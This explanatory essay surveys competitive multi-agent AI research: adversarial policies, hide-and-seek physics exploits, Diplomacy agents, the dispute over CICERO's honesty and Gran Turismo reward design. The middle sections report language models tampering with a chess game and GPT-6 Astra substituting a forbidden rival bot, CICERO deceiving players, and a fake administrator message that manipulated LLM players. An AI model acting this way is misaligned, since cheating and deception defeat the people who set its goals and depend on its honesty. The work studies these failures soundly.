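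The attack was weaker when the adversary had less freedom. In Sumo, the adversary loses if it falls, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse with ant bodies, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for the humanoid. Gleave and colleagues see this as evidence that an agent is easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of what the agent observes.

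These wins also depended on how the researchers defined winning. In the original You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stopped the runner received 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and 0 if it was not, while a blocker that let the runner through received −1,000. The blocker therefore had a reason to get up. In the original Sumo, a player who fell before being touched drew the game. Gleave and colleagues counted it as a win for the adversary when a fallen blocker stopped the runner or a Sumo victim fell untouched. The victims failed under either definition, since a runner that falls on open ground has not reached the finish line.

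Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner that practised only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. One that practised against both did better, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries then beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner. They still lay on the ground, but now they won by tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently removed the confusion, so the new adversaries had to use physical contact, which is closer to ordinary blocking.

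### Hide-and-seek, phase by phase

Unlike the wrestlers, who had only their bodies, the agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) could also use objects. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a square arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could grab an object to move it, or lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

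After that, each hider received +1 for every step in which all the hiders were out of sight and −1 for every step in which a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. This is not quite a win-only objective, because the reward depends on how long the hiders stay hidden rather than on who wins at the end. The agents received no reward for touching or moving objects, but they were penalized 10 points for going too far outside the play area.

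The agents trained by self-play, and their behaviour went through six phases. The first five counts are from Baker and colleagues and the last is from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*:

1. **Running and chasing.** From the start of training, the hiders learned to run away and the seekers to chase them.
2. **Forts.** After about 25 million games, the hiders used the preparation time to push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and hide inside.
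3. **Ramps.** After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the fort and jump in.
4. **Ramp defence.** Only 10 million games later, the hiders began to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.
5. **Box surfing.** At about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort.
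6. **Surf defence.** At 458 million games, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

The first four phases did not surprise the team, which then thought training was complete, but box surfing emerged 270 million games later.

Each strategy removed the advantage of the one before it, but later hiders kept their earlier skills, unlike players cycling through moves in rock-paper-scissors. A hider that locks the boxes still has to lock the ramps and build a fort. The last defence was incomplete because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. The hiders' average reward was still falling after they discovered this defence.

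The progression depended on the arena. The agents went through four phases in arenas without interior walls, and two when each team also had only one member. In the two-phase runs with varied starting positions, hiders ran away using boxes as moving shields. Varied arenas gave the agents more chances to come across a useful combination of actions.

It is less certain how general these skills were. Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five new tasks, such as counting hidden objects and building to a plan. Experience of hide-and-seek helped the agents learn faster and reach a better final result on three of the five, but the gains were small. On the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first phase, who had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from the later phases. The agents could build a fort in hide-and-seek, but there is little evidence that they had learned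 about building in general. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist outside the project, told Quanta Magazine that after Dota and StarCraft he saw no groundbreaking methods in the work.

### Tool use and errors in the physics

Forts, ramps and locked ramps use the objects as the designers intended, but box surfing depends on a shortcut in the simulation. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are not touching the ground, so an agent that grabs the box it is standing on drags the box along. A person standing on a crate could not do this, because there would be nothing outside the crate to push against.

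Packt Hub lists some of the other tricks the agents found. Hiders exploited errors in how the simulation handles contact between objects to push ramps out of the arena. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

The designers introduced the penalty of 10 to deter agents from running away. In a simpler version of the arena, they also penalised both sides for taking objects outside, which would discourage agents from removing ramps. They left box surfing possible, and the hiders learned to prevent it themselves.

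In another experiment, Baker and colleagues scattered food around the arena, rewarded the seekers for collecting it and gave the hiders the opposite reward. They expected this penalty to make the hiders build a large fort around the food. However, the seekers could still be pushed during the preparation time, when they could not move on their own. The hiders used that time to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

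After the preparation time, the hiders in that experiment also received a penalty for going too near the outer wall. Without this penalty, they learned the trap in half as many steps, and one of them stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long, and the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. They trapped the seekers in every version. Collision penalties in racing games can also have loopholes.

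### Language models told to win

Models can also exploit loopholes when the objective is an instruction instead of a training reward. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models that reason in writing before they act, including OpenAI's o1-preview, often tried to interfere with the game instead of outplaying the engine. Other models, such as GPT-4o, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

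In StarSkirmish, a more recent amateur contest, language models have an hour to write a program, or bot, that plays StarCraft: Brood War. The bots play one another and bots written by people. According to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas para intentar vencer a los* (2026), no model's bot had outperformed the best human-written ones, though those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest.

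In October 2026 these two models entered a longer event where they could keep improving their bots as they advanced through stronger opponents. When its bot stopped making progress, Astra downloaded the code of Stardust, a leading bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and used it in place of its own. Kai McPheeters, who runs the contest, noticed and restored Astra's earlier code. Hours later he reported that Astra had beaten higher-level bots with its own program.

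This account rests on McPheeters's posts, and the press reports differ in detail. Infobae reports that Astra replaced its bot with Stardust. Bauer, citing the gaming site Kotaku in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*, writes that it built Stardust's code into its own work. McPheeters first wrote that the model had become frustrated. He later added that nobody can know whether it was frustrated in a human sense or had simply calculated that using another program was the most efficient way to win.

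Nobody trained these models for the contests by self-play. Their general abilities came from other training. A hide-and-seek agent finds a loophole over millions of games in which small accidents happen to be rewarded. Astra didn't need that search because it already knew how to find and run other people's code. The cases are alike only in that the objective specified the result and did not itself rule out the shortcut.

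### When is a loophole cheating?

In the ordinary sense, a player cheats by breaking a rule it could have followed. By that standard, the StarSkirmish models fairly clearly cheated, if the reports are accurate. Bauer writes that they could practise against established bots but that the contest expressly forbade them to read the source code. The chess models also acted outside the rules of their game, since altering the record of a position is not a move in chess.

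The hide-and-seek agents broke no rule, because their only rules were the software and the reward, and box surfing was good play under those rules. Calling it cheating would assume that the agents knew how boxes were supposed to behave, but they had no way to tell the simulation's intended physics from a programmer's mistake. The adversary that lay on the ground also broke no rule, because the game allowed it and Gleave and colleagues had defined the result as a win.

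Another possible test is whether the other side can respond, but some ordinary good play would fail it. Hiders could stop box surfing by locking the boxes, which made the contest richer. If hiders push the ramps out of the world, seekers permanently lose a tool. But seekers are also helpless against a fort with no way in, which the designers hoped hiders would build.

The purpose of a contest is a good guide to whether its designer should close a loophole. Baker and colleagues wanted to see what competition would produce, so it was a useful result when agents unexpectedly dragged a box while standing on it. If they had wanted skills for a real robot, which cannot do this, the loophole would have been a serious fault. StarSkirmish is meant to compare the programs that models can write, so a win with Stardust would have measured Nielsen's programming rather than a model's, whether or not a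 rule forbade using it.

Under the rules Memorial University publishes for another StarCraft bot contest, every entrant's source code becomes public afterwards, so anyone can study a rival's work before the next event. Nielsen also made the code for his bot Stardust public, but its licence forbids entering modified versions in StarCraft AI contests without his written consent. He added that condition because entrants had submitted many barely altered copies of his previous bot, Locutus, to tournaments in 2018.

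## Diplomacy: when winning depends on other players' conventions

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. On each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Attacks usually need support, so a player who cooperates with nobody rarely gets far. Promises are not binding, and only one player can win outright.

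Researchers also use a "no-press" version, in which players send no messages and can signal only through their moves. If a game ends in a draw, researchers often divide one point among the players in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61%, 24% and 15%. This departs slightly from a win-only objective, because a player in a strong position scores something without winning. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

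### Why equilibrium play is no longer safe

In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average. This guarantee fails with three players, even if their scores always add up to the same total.

Suppose A, B and C each secretly name a partner, and two players who name each other split a prize. If A and B name each other and C names A, C gets nothing, but no player can gain by changing their choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. There are similar equilibria in which A pairs with C, or B with C. C cannot work out the best choice from the rules alone, because it depends on whom the others name.

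Diplomacy has many such situations. Two allies who want to take a defended province may need one unit to move in and the other to support it, and the support order must match the move exactly. If both move or both support, the attack fails. One group of players might get used to the western ally moving, and another to the eastern ally moving. Either habit works within its own group, but a player who brings one group's habit to the other will keep giving the wrong order.

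Such a habit is a convention, which survives without the sanctions a norm needs because anyone who departs from it alone does worse. Self-play can find a convention that works among copies of the same agent, but the rules and the reward contain no information about which convention people use.

### Learning without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, by self-play alone, without human games or shaped rewards. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so one network proposes a short list for each player, and a second estimates the value of the resulting positions. A search then looks for an approximate equilibrium among the listed options and tries small changes to the best ones, altering the orders of neighbouring units together. The search results serve as training targets for both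 networks.

In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its overall score was 78%. But an adversary that started from DORA's networks beat it in 90.5% of games. This was possible because the guarantee applies only to an exact equilibrium, and DORA had approximated one.

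In the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, learned from human games and also uses search. The "human-start agent" used the same kind of self-play as DORA but began with networks trained on human games. During training, it considered only moves proposed by its original human-trained network.

| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
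|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Neither DORA nor SearchBot was simply better than the other. DORA scored below par among SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot scored almost nothing among DORAs. Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates people, DORA scored 22.8% and SearchBot scored 49.4%.

These results could partly reflect differences in skill or network design. The researchers therefore trained DORA a second time from different random starting weights. One copy from one run scored 7.5% among six copies from the other, and the reverse match-up gave 3.2%. Both runs used the same rules, reward and training method, so incompatible conventions are the most likely explanation for the low scores.

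### Staying close to human play

One remedy is to learn how people play and stay near it. A network can learn to imitate people from records of their games, but the result is usually weaker than the people it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. Each player in its calculation maximises

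expected value − λ · Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)], summed over all moves a.

Here π(a) is the probability that the player chooses move a, and τ(a) is the probability that the imitation network gives it. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

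If the other players' policies are fixed, each move has an expected value Q(a). At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one move to another must bring no gain, so Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] is the same for every move. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose the first of two moves 90% of the time and the second 10%, and the moves are worth 0 and 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the second move has a weight of 0.1 · e⁵, or 14.8, against 0.9 for the first, so its probability is 94%. With λ = 1, its weight is 0.16 and its probability 15%. A move that people never make gets a probability of zero at any λ, however good it is.

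The other players' policies are not fixed, so piKL repeats the calculation for every player and averages the results. One version averages the replies in the same way as fictitious play. As λ approaches zero, each reply becomes an ordinary best response, so this version becomes fictitious play.

AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty. In Diplomacy, the human games also provide information about which conventions the other players follow, and no amount of self-play can supply that.

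In no-press Diplomacy with λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders as accurately as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network when playing against six copies of it. DORA's policy predicted only 29.1% of human orders. With λ = 0.001, piKL averaged 32.9% in a mixed pool of eight agents, and a similar search without the penalty averaged 31.3%. The gain is small, but the search without the penalty also chose among moves that the imitation network had suggested, so it was already fairly close to human play.

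### Diplodocus against people

Diplodocus, the agent in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), applied piKL during self-play as well as in its final games. Because some people stick to familiar moves more than others, Diplodocus draws λ at random from a range of values when it predicts what the players will do. It then chooses its own orders with a very small λ, usually 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to choose whatever scores best against opponents it expects to play much as people do.

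In a 200-game tournament, 62 people played against DORA, two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, an agent trained as a best response to the imitation network. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage collusion. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, including the programs, who played at least five games.

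| Participant | Games | Average score | Elo rating | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 181 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | −20 | 32 |

The programs' averages have standard errors of three or four percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore say the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DORA's training method had beaten top players in the two-player version, but here it produced a roughly average player.

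Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. One noted that DORA, playing France, attacked Italy, its only ally. The same expert wrote that DORA did not seem to account for "vindictiveness", and another wrote that it had a habit of annoying many players. In DORA's training, all seven players followed the same policy, which had no reason to retaliate unless doing so improved the result. People retaliate anyway, so an attack that was sound in training could make a lasting enemy in a game against them.

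All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". They also disagreed about how well Diplodocus-High cooperated, so their comments are better evidence of DORA's faults than of how Diplodocus treats its allies.

### CICERO learns to negotiate

Without messages, an agent needs to match people's moves. In the full game, it also has to talk to them. CICERO, which Meta introduced in November 2022, combines a language model with a version of piKL. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the model learned from about 40,000 online games containing nearly 13 million messages. During a turn, CICERO works as follows:

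1. An imitation network reads the board and the conversations and estimates what people would do next.
2. Starting from these estimates, piKL predicts each player's orders, and CICERO chooses a strong reply.
3. The language model writes a message that fits CICERO's planned orders and the orders it would like from the recipient.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken CICERO's position.

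CICERO recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, without explicitly classifying other players' messages as true or false. A player's promise to retreat makes retreating more likely in the imitation network's estimate, τ(a). But if the player would gain enough by attacking instead, the exponential term in piKL outweighs the promise and CICERO prepares for an attack.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once, and came second among the 19 who played at least five games. The league disclosed on its website that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the opponents that a program was in their games. One player voiced a suspicion after a game, but no message during play suggested that anyone had recognised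 CICERO as a program.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They used games in which players appeared to be telling the truth to link messages to plans. CICERO's messages to every player were also supposed to reflect the orders it planned to give that turn. They chose this partly because it made coordination easier, although it risked revealing an attack to the victim. A filter that blocked damaging messages reduced that risk, so CICERO could withhold a plan without lying about it.

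Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute the claim of honesty. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and give examples from CICERO's games:

- Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, told Germany that it was ready to attack.
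- Playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The broken agreement with Russia is consistent with CICERO's design. A message could match CICERO's plan when sent and become false when the plan changed, and the search placed no separate value on keeping promises. At most, the small penalty for departing from human play favoured the orders people usually give after such a conversation, but people often break their word in Diplomacy.

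The promise to England is harder to reconcile with the claim of honesty. Park and colleagues call it premeditated because CICERO made it after agreeing on the invasion with Germany, so a later change of mind does not explain it. But CICERO planned only its orders for the current turn, and a model of human behaviour supplied the future orders that its messages referred to. It may have made the promise because people in that position tend to, without planning a betrayal several turns ahead. England would have been given the same false belief either way, and Park and colleagues' definition of deception deliberately avoids requiring the system to have beliefs or intentions. The definition does require a regular pattern, and selected examples cannot show how often the behaviour occurred.

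Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure how often CICERO and people broke their commitments in 24 new games in which people knew that some opponents were programs. Software compared the moves players promised with their final orders, and flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. These rates suggest that CICERO kept its word more often than people did. However, when the researchers checked a sample of the flags, only about half were correct, and the software could not detect a false offer of alliance or an invented phone call.

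The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies and 7.1% of other people's. They were poor judges, recognising only five of the 45 messages that other people admitted were lies. Knowing that programs were playing may also have made them more suspicious.

About 5% of the messages people sent to CICERO were deliberate lies (273 in total), compared with about 2% of the messages they sent to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to players' belief that CICERO does not hold grudges. The belief had some basis, because CICERO did not model how a conversation would affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game.

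It is also unclear how much deception helped CICERO win. Park and colleagues say deception contributed to an overwhelming victory in the game with the promise to England. In the later study, CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 of the 24 games, compared with about 14 expected wins if all the players had been equally good. Yet people followed only 10.9% of its attempts to change their moves, compared with 21.1% of other people's attempts. In another 180 games, played only between copies of CICERO, the most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres on average, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This suggests CICERO won mainly through tactics, although games between copies cannot show how much it gained by misleading people.

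*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses CICERO's estimates of who benefits from a move to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

### General-purpose language models

More recent projects have used language models to choose moves as well as write messages. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned for no-press Diplomacy. It averaged 23.0% across a pool of opponents that included CICERO, playing alone against six copies of each. All the agents played without search, which CICERO normally relies on heavily to choose its orders.

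Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested models with no special training for the game. The software described the board in words and listed the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, but 6% to 14% of orders were still invalid. These results predate the current generation of models. They also measure success against only one opponent, and DORA's results show how much a score can change when the other six players are different.

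OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with its neighbours even when its army was large. With negotiation, it outscored Kimi-K2, another strong model, by an average of only 0.65 points, a gap that chance could easily explain. Without negotiation, it led by 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. Each model played only 20 games in each condition, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

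The small models often ordered their units to hold, so the researchers changed the instructions to tell them that holding wasted turns and attacking won games. With the most aggressive wording, Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games instead of three. The weights stayed the same, so the models could already play more aggressively and only needed instructions to do so.

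In another experiment, Turkey began with six enemies, all controlled by Mistral-Small, and had one round of messages to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked considerably better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The researchers also gave Turkey a message posing as an administrator's command, which told the recipient to obey. This message succeeded about as often as the best form of persuasion but improved relations more than twice as much. Diplomacy lets players write whatever they like, so the message broke no rule of the game, though it exploited the software instead of persuading a player. Because the researchers supplied the message, the experiment does not show whether a model told only to win would discover the trick.

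## Gran Turismo: writing sportsmanship into the reward

Diplomacy players who resent an attack have to retaliate themselves, but in motor racing, officials called stewards review collisions during the race and decide which drivers to penalise. A driver who gains places by pushing rivals off the track may soon lose those places, and in extreme cases the stewards disqualify the driver.

Sony AI faced this problem when it built Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) to race the world's best Gran Turismo Sport players. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain that drivers accept a little accidental contact, and that stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affected the cars. Stewards apply written rules with a shared sense of fair driving. During training, the game reported only whether GT Sophy had touched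 another car, not whether a steward would have penalised it.

### The reward, term by term

GT Sophy trained on a weighted sum of up to eight reward terms, rather than on winning alone. The game data supplied these terms ten times a second, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand for each of the three tracks.

| Term | What it added or subtracted |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Added the distance gained along the centre of the track, but nothing while off course |
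| Passing bonus | Added the distance gained on each nearby opponent and subtracted any distance lost |
| Off-course penalty | Subtracted time off course, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Wall penalty | Subtracted time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Subtracted an amount that grew as the tyres slid away from the direction they pointed |
| Any-collision penalty | Subtracted a fixed amount for touching another car, whoever was at fault |
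| Rear-end penalty | Subtracted the square of the difference in velocity when hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Subtracted a further fixed amount for contact that was probably GT Sophy's fault |

The Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest track, was the only one with the unsporting-collision penalty. It had no tyre-slip penalty, and its off-course penalty grew with speed instead of speed squared.

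With only the progress reward, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect the reward without risking a crash. The passing bonus gave it a reason to overtake. The bonus also subtracted points for losing ground, so the agent could not profit by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car, and it had a reason to defend its position.

No term in the reward depended on the finishing order. Most training drives lasted 150 seconds and stopped without a result. The discount factor was 0.9896 per step, so a reward 30 seconds away counted for about 4% as much as an immediate one. This may help explain why, as Wurman and colleagues noticed, GT Sophy would fight to pass an opponent who was about to serve a penalty when it could have waited and passed easily.

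### From timid to reckless

In July 2021, GT Sophy beat three of the world's top drivers in time trials, where each car drives alone. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the agent took longer to learn to drive near other cars than to drive fast.

The first agents to race against staff at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, had trained with a penalty for every collision. They were sometimes too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way to them. The penalty applied even when the other driver was at fault, so the agents learned to stay away from anyone who might hit them. To demonstrate the effect, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

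The team then tried to penalise only collisions the agent caused. It considered training a classifier to identify the driver at fault, but had too few labelled collisions, so it wrote rules by hand, based on the examples it had and conversations with stewards. Every version left loopholes, and the agents learned to hit opponents in ways the rules did not count as their fault. Sony AI gives no examples of these loopholes. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to assign blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive.

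Just over a week before a public event in July 2021, the latest agents raced against some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. The agents rammed opponents out of the way and blocked overtaking attempts too aggressively. The feedback was that officials would throw them out of the public event.

In the remaining week, the team combined the two approaches. The agent now received a small penalty for any contact and a larger one for rear-ending another car. At Sarthe, it also received a larger penalty for other clearly unsporting contact, which included side-swiping a car on a straight and most collisions in bends, except those where another car hit the agent from behind.

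The team also changed other training settings that week and tested a new batch of agents to select the best, so we cannot credit the July improvement to the new penalties alone. A later experiment isolates their effect better. Wurman and colleagues retrained the October version once without the any-collision penalty and once with no collision penalties at all. Both changes made the agents notably more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsporting.

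### Why a small penalty can be enough

A simplified example shows why the size of the broad penalty matters. Suppose gaining a place is worth 1 point, a fair attempt to pass causes accidental contact one time in ten, and the penalty for any contact is c points. A fair attempt is then worth 1 − 0.1c on average. Shoving the rival aside always causes contact, so it is worth 1 − c.

If c is below 1, the agent gains by shoving. If c is above 10, even a fair attempt to pass loses points on average, so the agent does better by giving way. If c is between 1 and 10, the agent gains by trying to pass fairly but not by shoving.

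Now suppose a narrower rule deducts 20 points, but only for contact it classifies as the agent's fault. Fair racing incurs almost no penalty, so the agent avoids the timidity. But if the rule misses one kind of shove, that shove still earns the agent the full point. Raising the penalty from 20 to 200 makes no difference, because it never applies to that shove. A small penalty for all contact also covers the missed shove, so the designer does not have to foresee every kind.

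The penalty for any collision works only if the agent can race closely without hitting others too often. If it makes contact in eight attempts out of ten, the useful range for c shrinks to between 1 and 1.25. This fits Sony AI's explanation that the penalty no longer made the agents timid because they had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents.

The narrow penalties still helped because some kinds of contact gain a driver more than others and may need a larger deterrent. At Sarthe, where high speeds made collisions hard to avoid, simply increasing the any-collision penalty made the agent drive very timidly. The unsporting-collision penalty discouraged the worst contact while keeping the penalty for an innocent bump low.

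### The July defeat and the October rematch

Four GT Sophy cars raced against four of the best human players at the July event. Points depended on finishing position, and the final race, at Sarthe, counted double. The humans won 86–70. GT Sophy's cars received two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers received one infraction.

For the rematch on 21 October, the researchers enlarged the network and improved the training and the opponents. GT Sophy won 104–52. At Sarthe its cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small for a precise comparison, but they don't suggest that GT Sophy drove more cleanly than people. The stewards found its driving acceptable, which they would not have said of the agents from the week before the July event.

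Both the reward and the way the researchers chose among saved versions influenced this behaviour. Performance varied from one version to the next, so they filtered thousands by measures such as lap times and collisions. A committee watched videos of the best and chose a few finalists. Test drivers then raced against the finalists, and the drivers' opinions influenced the final choice.

In the crowded start at Sarthe, a group of GT Sophy cars could get through the first bends fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when they raced humans. The October team therefore used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver, slid off the track and fell to last place before recovering to win the race.

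### Opponents teach manners too

Plain self-play was poor preparation for racing against people. A human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would before a difficult corner. An agent that has raced only copies of itself has not learned to allow for this, so it may hit the car in front and be penalized. One driver's mistake can therefore make another driver appear to be at fault, whereas in Go an opponent's poor move usually helps the other player.

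Training against copies of the agent also leaves some situations unexplored. If every opponent keeps to the right on a long straight, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving there. The researchers therefore added the game's own computer drivers, selected older agents, and scripted opponents that followed particular lines.

To measure how opponents affected speed and sportsmanship, the researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three opponent populations. The agents raced in teams of four at Sarthe against the October version of GT Sophy. Each agent's result was its average over ten seven-lap races. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough estimate of how often stewards might impose a penalty.

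| Training opponents | Competitiveness | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The game's computer drivers only | Middling | Caused many collisions |
| Older agents prone to causing accidents | Poor | Avoided other cars |
| Computer drivers and well-behaved older agents | Best | Fewest unsporting collisions |

The game's computer drivers behaved too much alike, so agents that trained only against them did not learn to handle other kinds of driving. Near aggressive opponents, collisions were likely whatever the agent did, so it learned to keep its distance. Sony AI compares this to "learned helplessness". The simplified example also predicts this, because reckless opponents raise the chance of contact during a fair attempt to pass.

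The test somewhat favoured the mixed population, because the October GT Sophy had trained against that same mixture and its driving style was probably more familiar to agents from that group. Five agents per group is also a small sample. Still, the groups' conduct differed considerably even though they all had the same penalties, so changing the reward without considering the opponents would have addressed only part of the cause.

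### Later Gran Turismo agents

Sony AI kept the combination of broad and narrow penalties. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward terms for a later GT Sophy in Gran Turismo 7. One term penalises any collision, and another is designed to determine fault and grows with the square of the difference in velocity. Other terms penalise jerky steering.

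Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model could write such a reward from a short instruction to win while obeying racing rules and showing good sportsmanship. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reward functions as code, and the researchers trained agents on them. GPT-4.1 compared the agents' driving and chose the best one. A researcher then commented on its behaviour, and GPT-4o revised the reward. Each run repeated this process four times.

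The trained agents started last in races against 19 of the game's computer drivers. The researchers measured how long each agent spent touching other cars and how long it was off the track. They measured time off the track because some agents had gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. An agent passed if it did no worse on each measure than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The table shows the results of ten runs with each method.

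| Method | Passed both limits | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, with comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The agents without human comments usually failed even though their instructions also asked for good sportsmanship. This suggests that a person who could watch the driving supplied something that the instructions and the model's own comments did not. However, the limits are a crude test of sportsmanship, because time in contact does not depend on who caused it. People also don't always agree about what good racing looks like. When people familiar with the game compared pairs of agents, they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, and the language model agreed with them 74.1% of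 the time.

A reward can agree with a good one on a sample of driving and still produce worse conduct once an agent has trained to maximise it. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights in one poor reward until its scores correlated almost perfectly with those from their best reward. The retrained agent finished higher but had more collisions.

Another way to control conduct is to limit contact when choosing the finished agent. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) selected the version with the largest winning margin among those that spent less time in contact than a human champion's worst result. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) instead describes building sportsmanship rules into racing systems, such as a ban on cutting in front of an attacker who would then have to brake or risk a crash.

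### Drones with almost nothing but the race

If no steward judges the result, designers can come much closer to rewarding only the win. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drone policies against each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its rival, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost 2 points for a crash that ended the flight, 0.1 for each step in contact, and a small amount for rapid rotation.

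This reward produced better racers than a reward for progress towards the next gate. In simulated races, the policy won 91% of the time on average against three alternatives. On tracks with obstacles, an agent that trained alone for progress completed none of its 50 three-lap runs, because its reward discouraged it from moving away from a gate to go round an obstacle.

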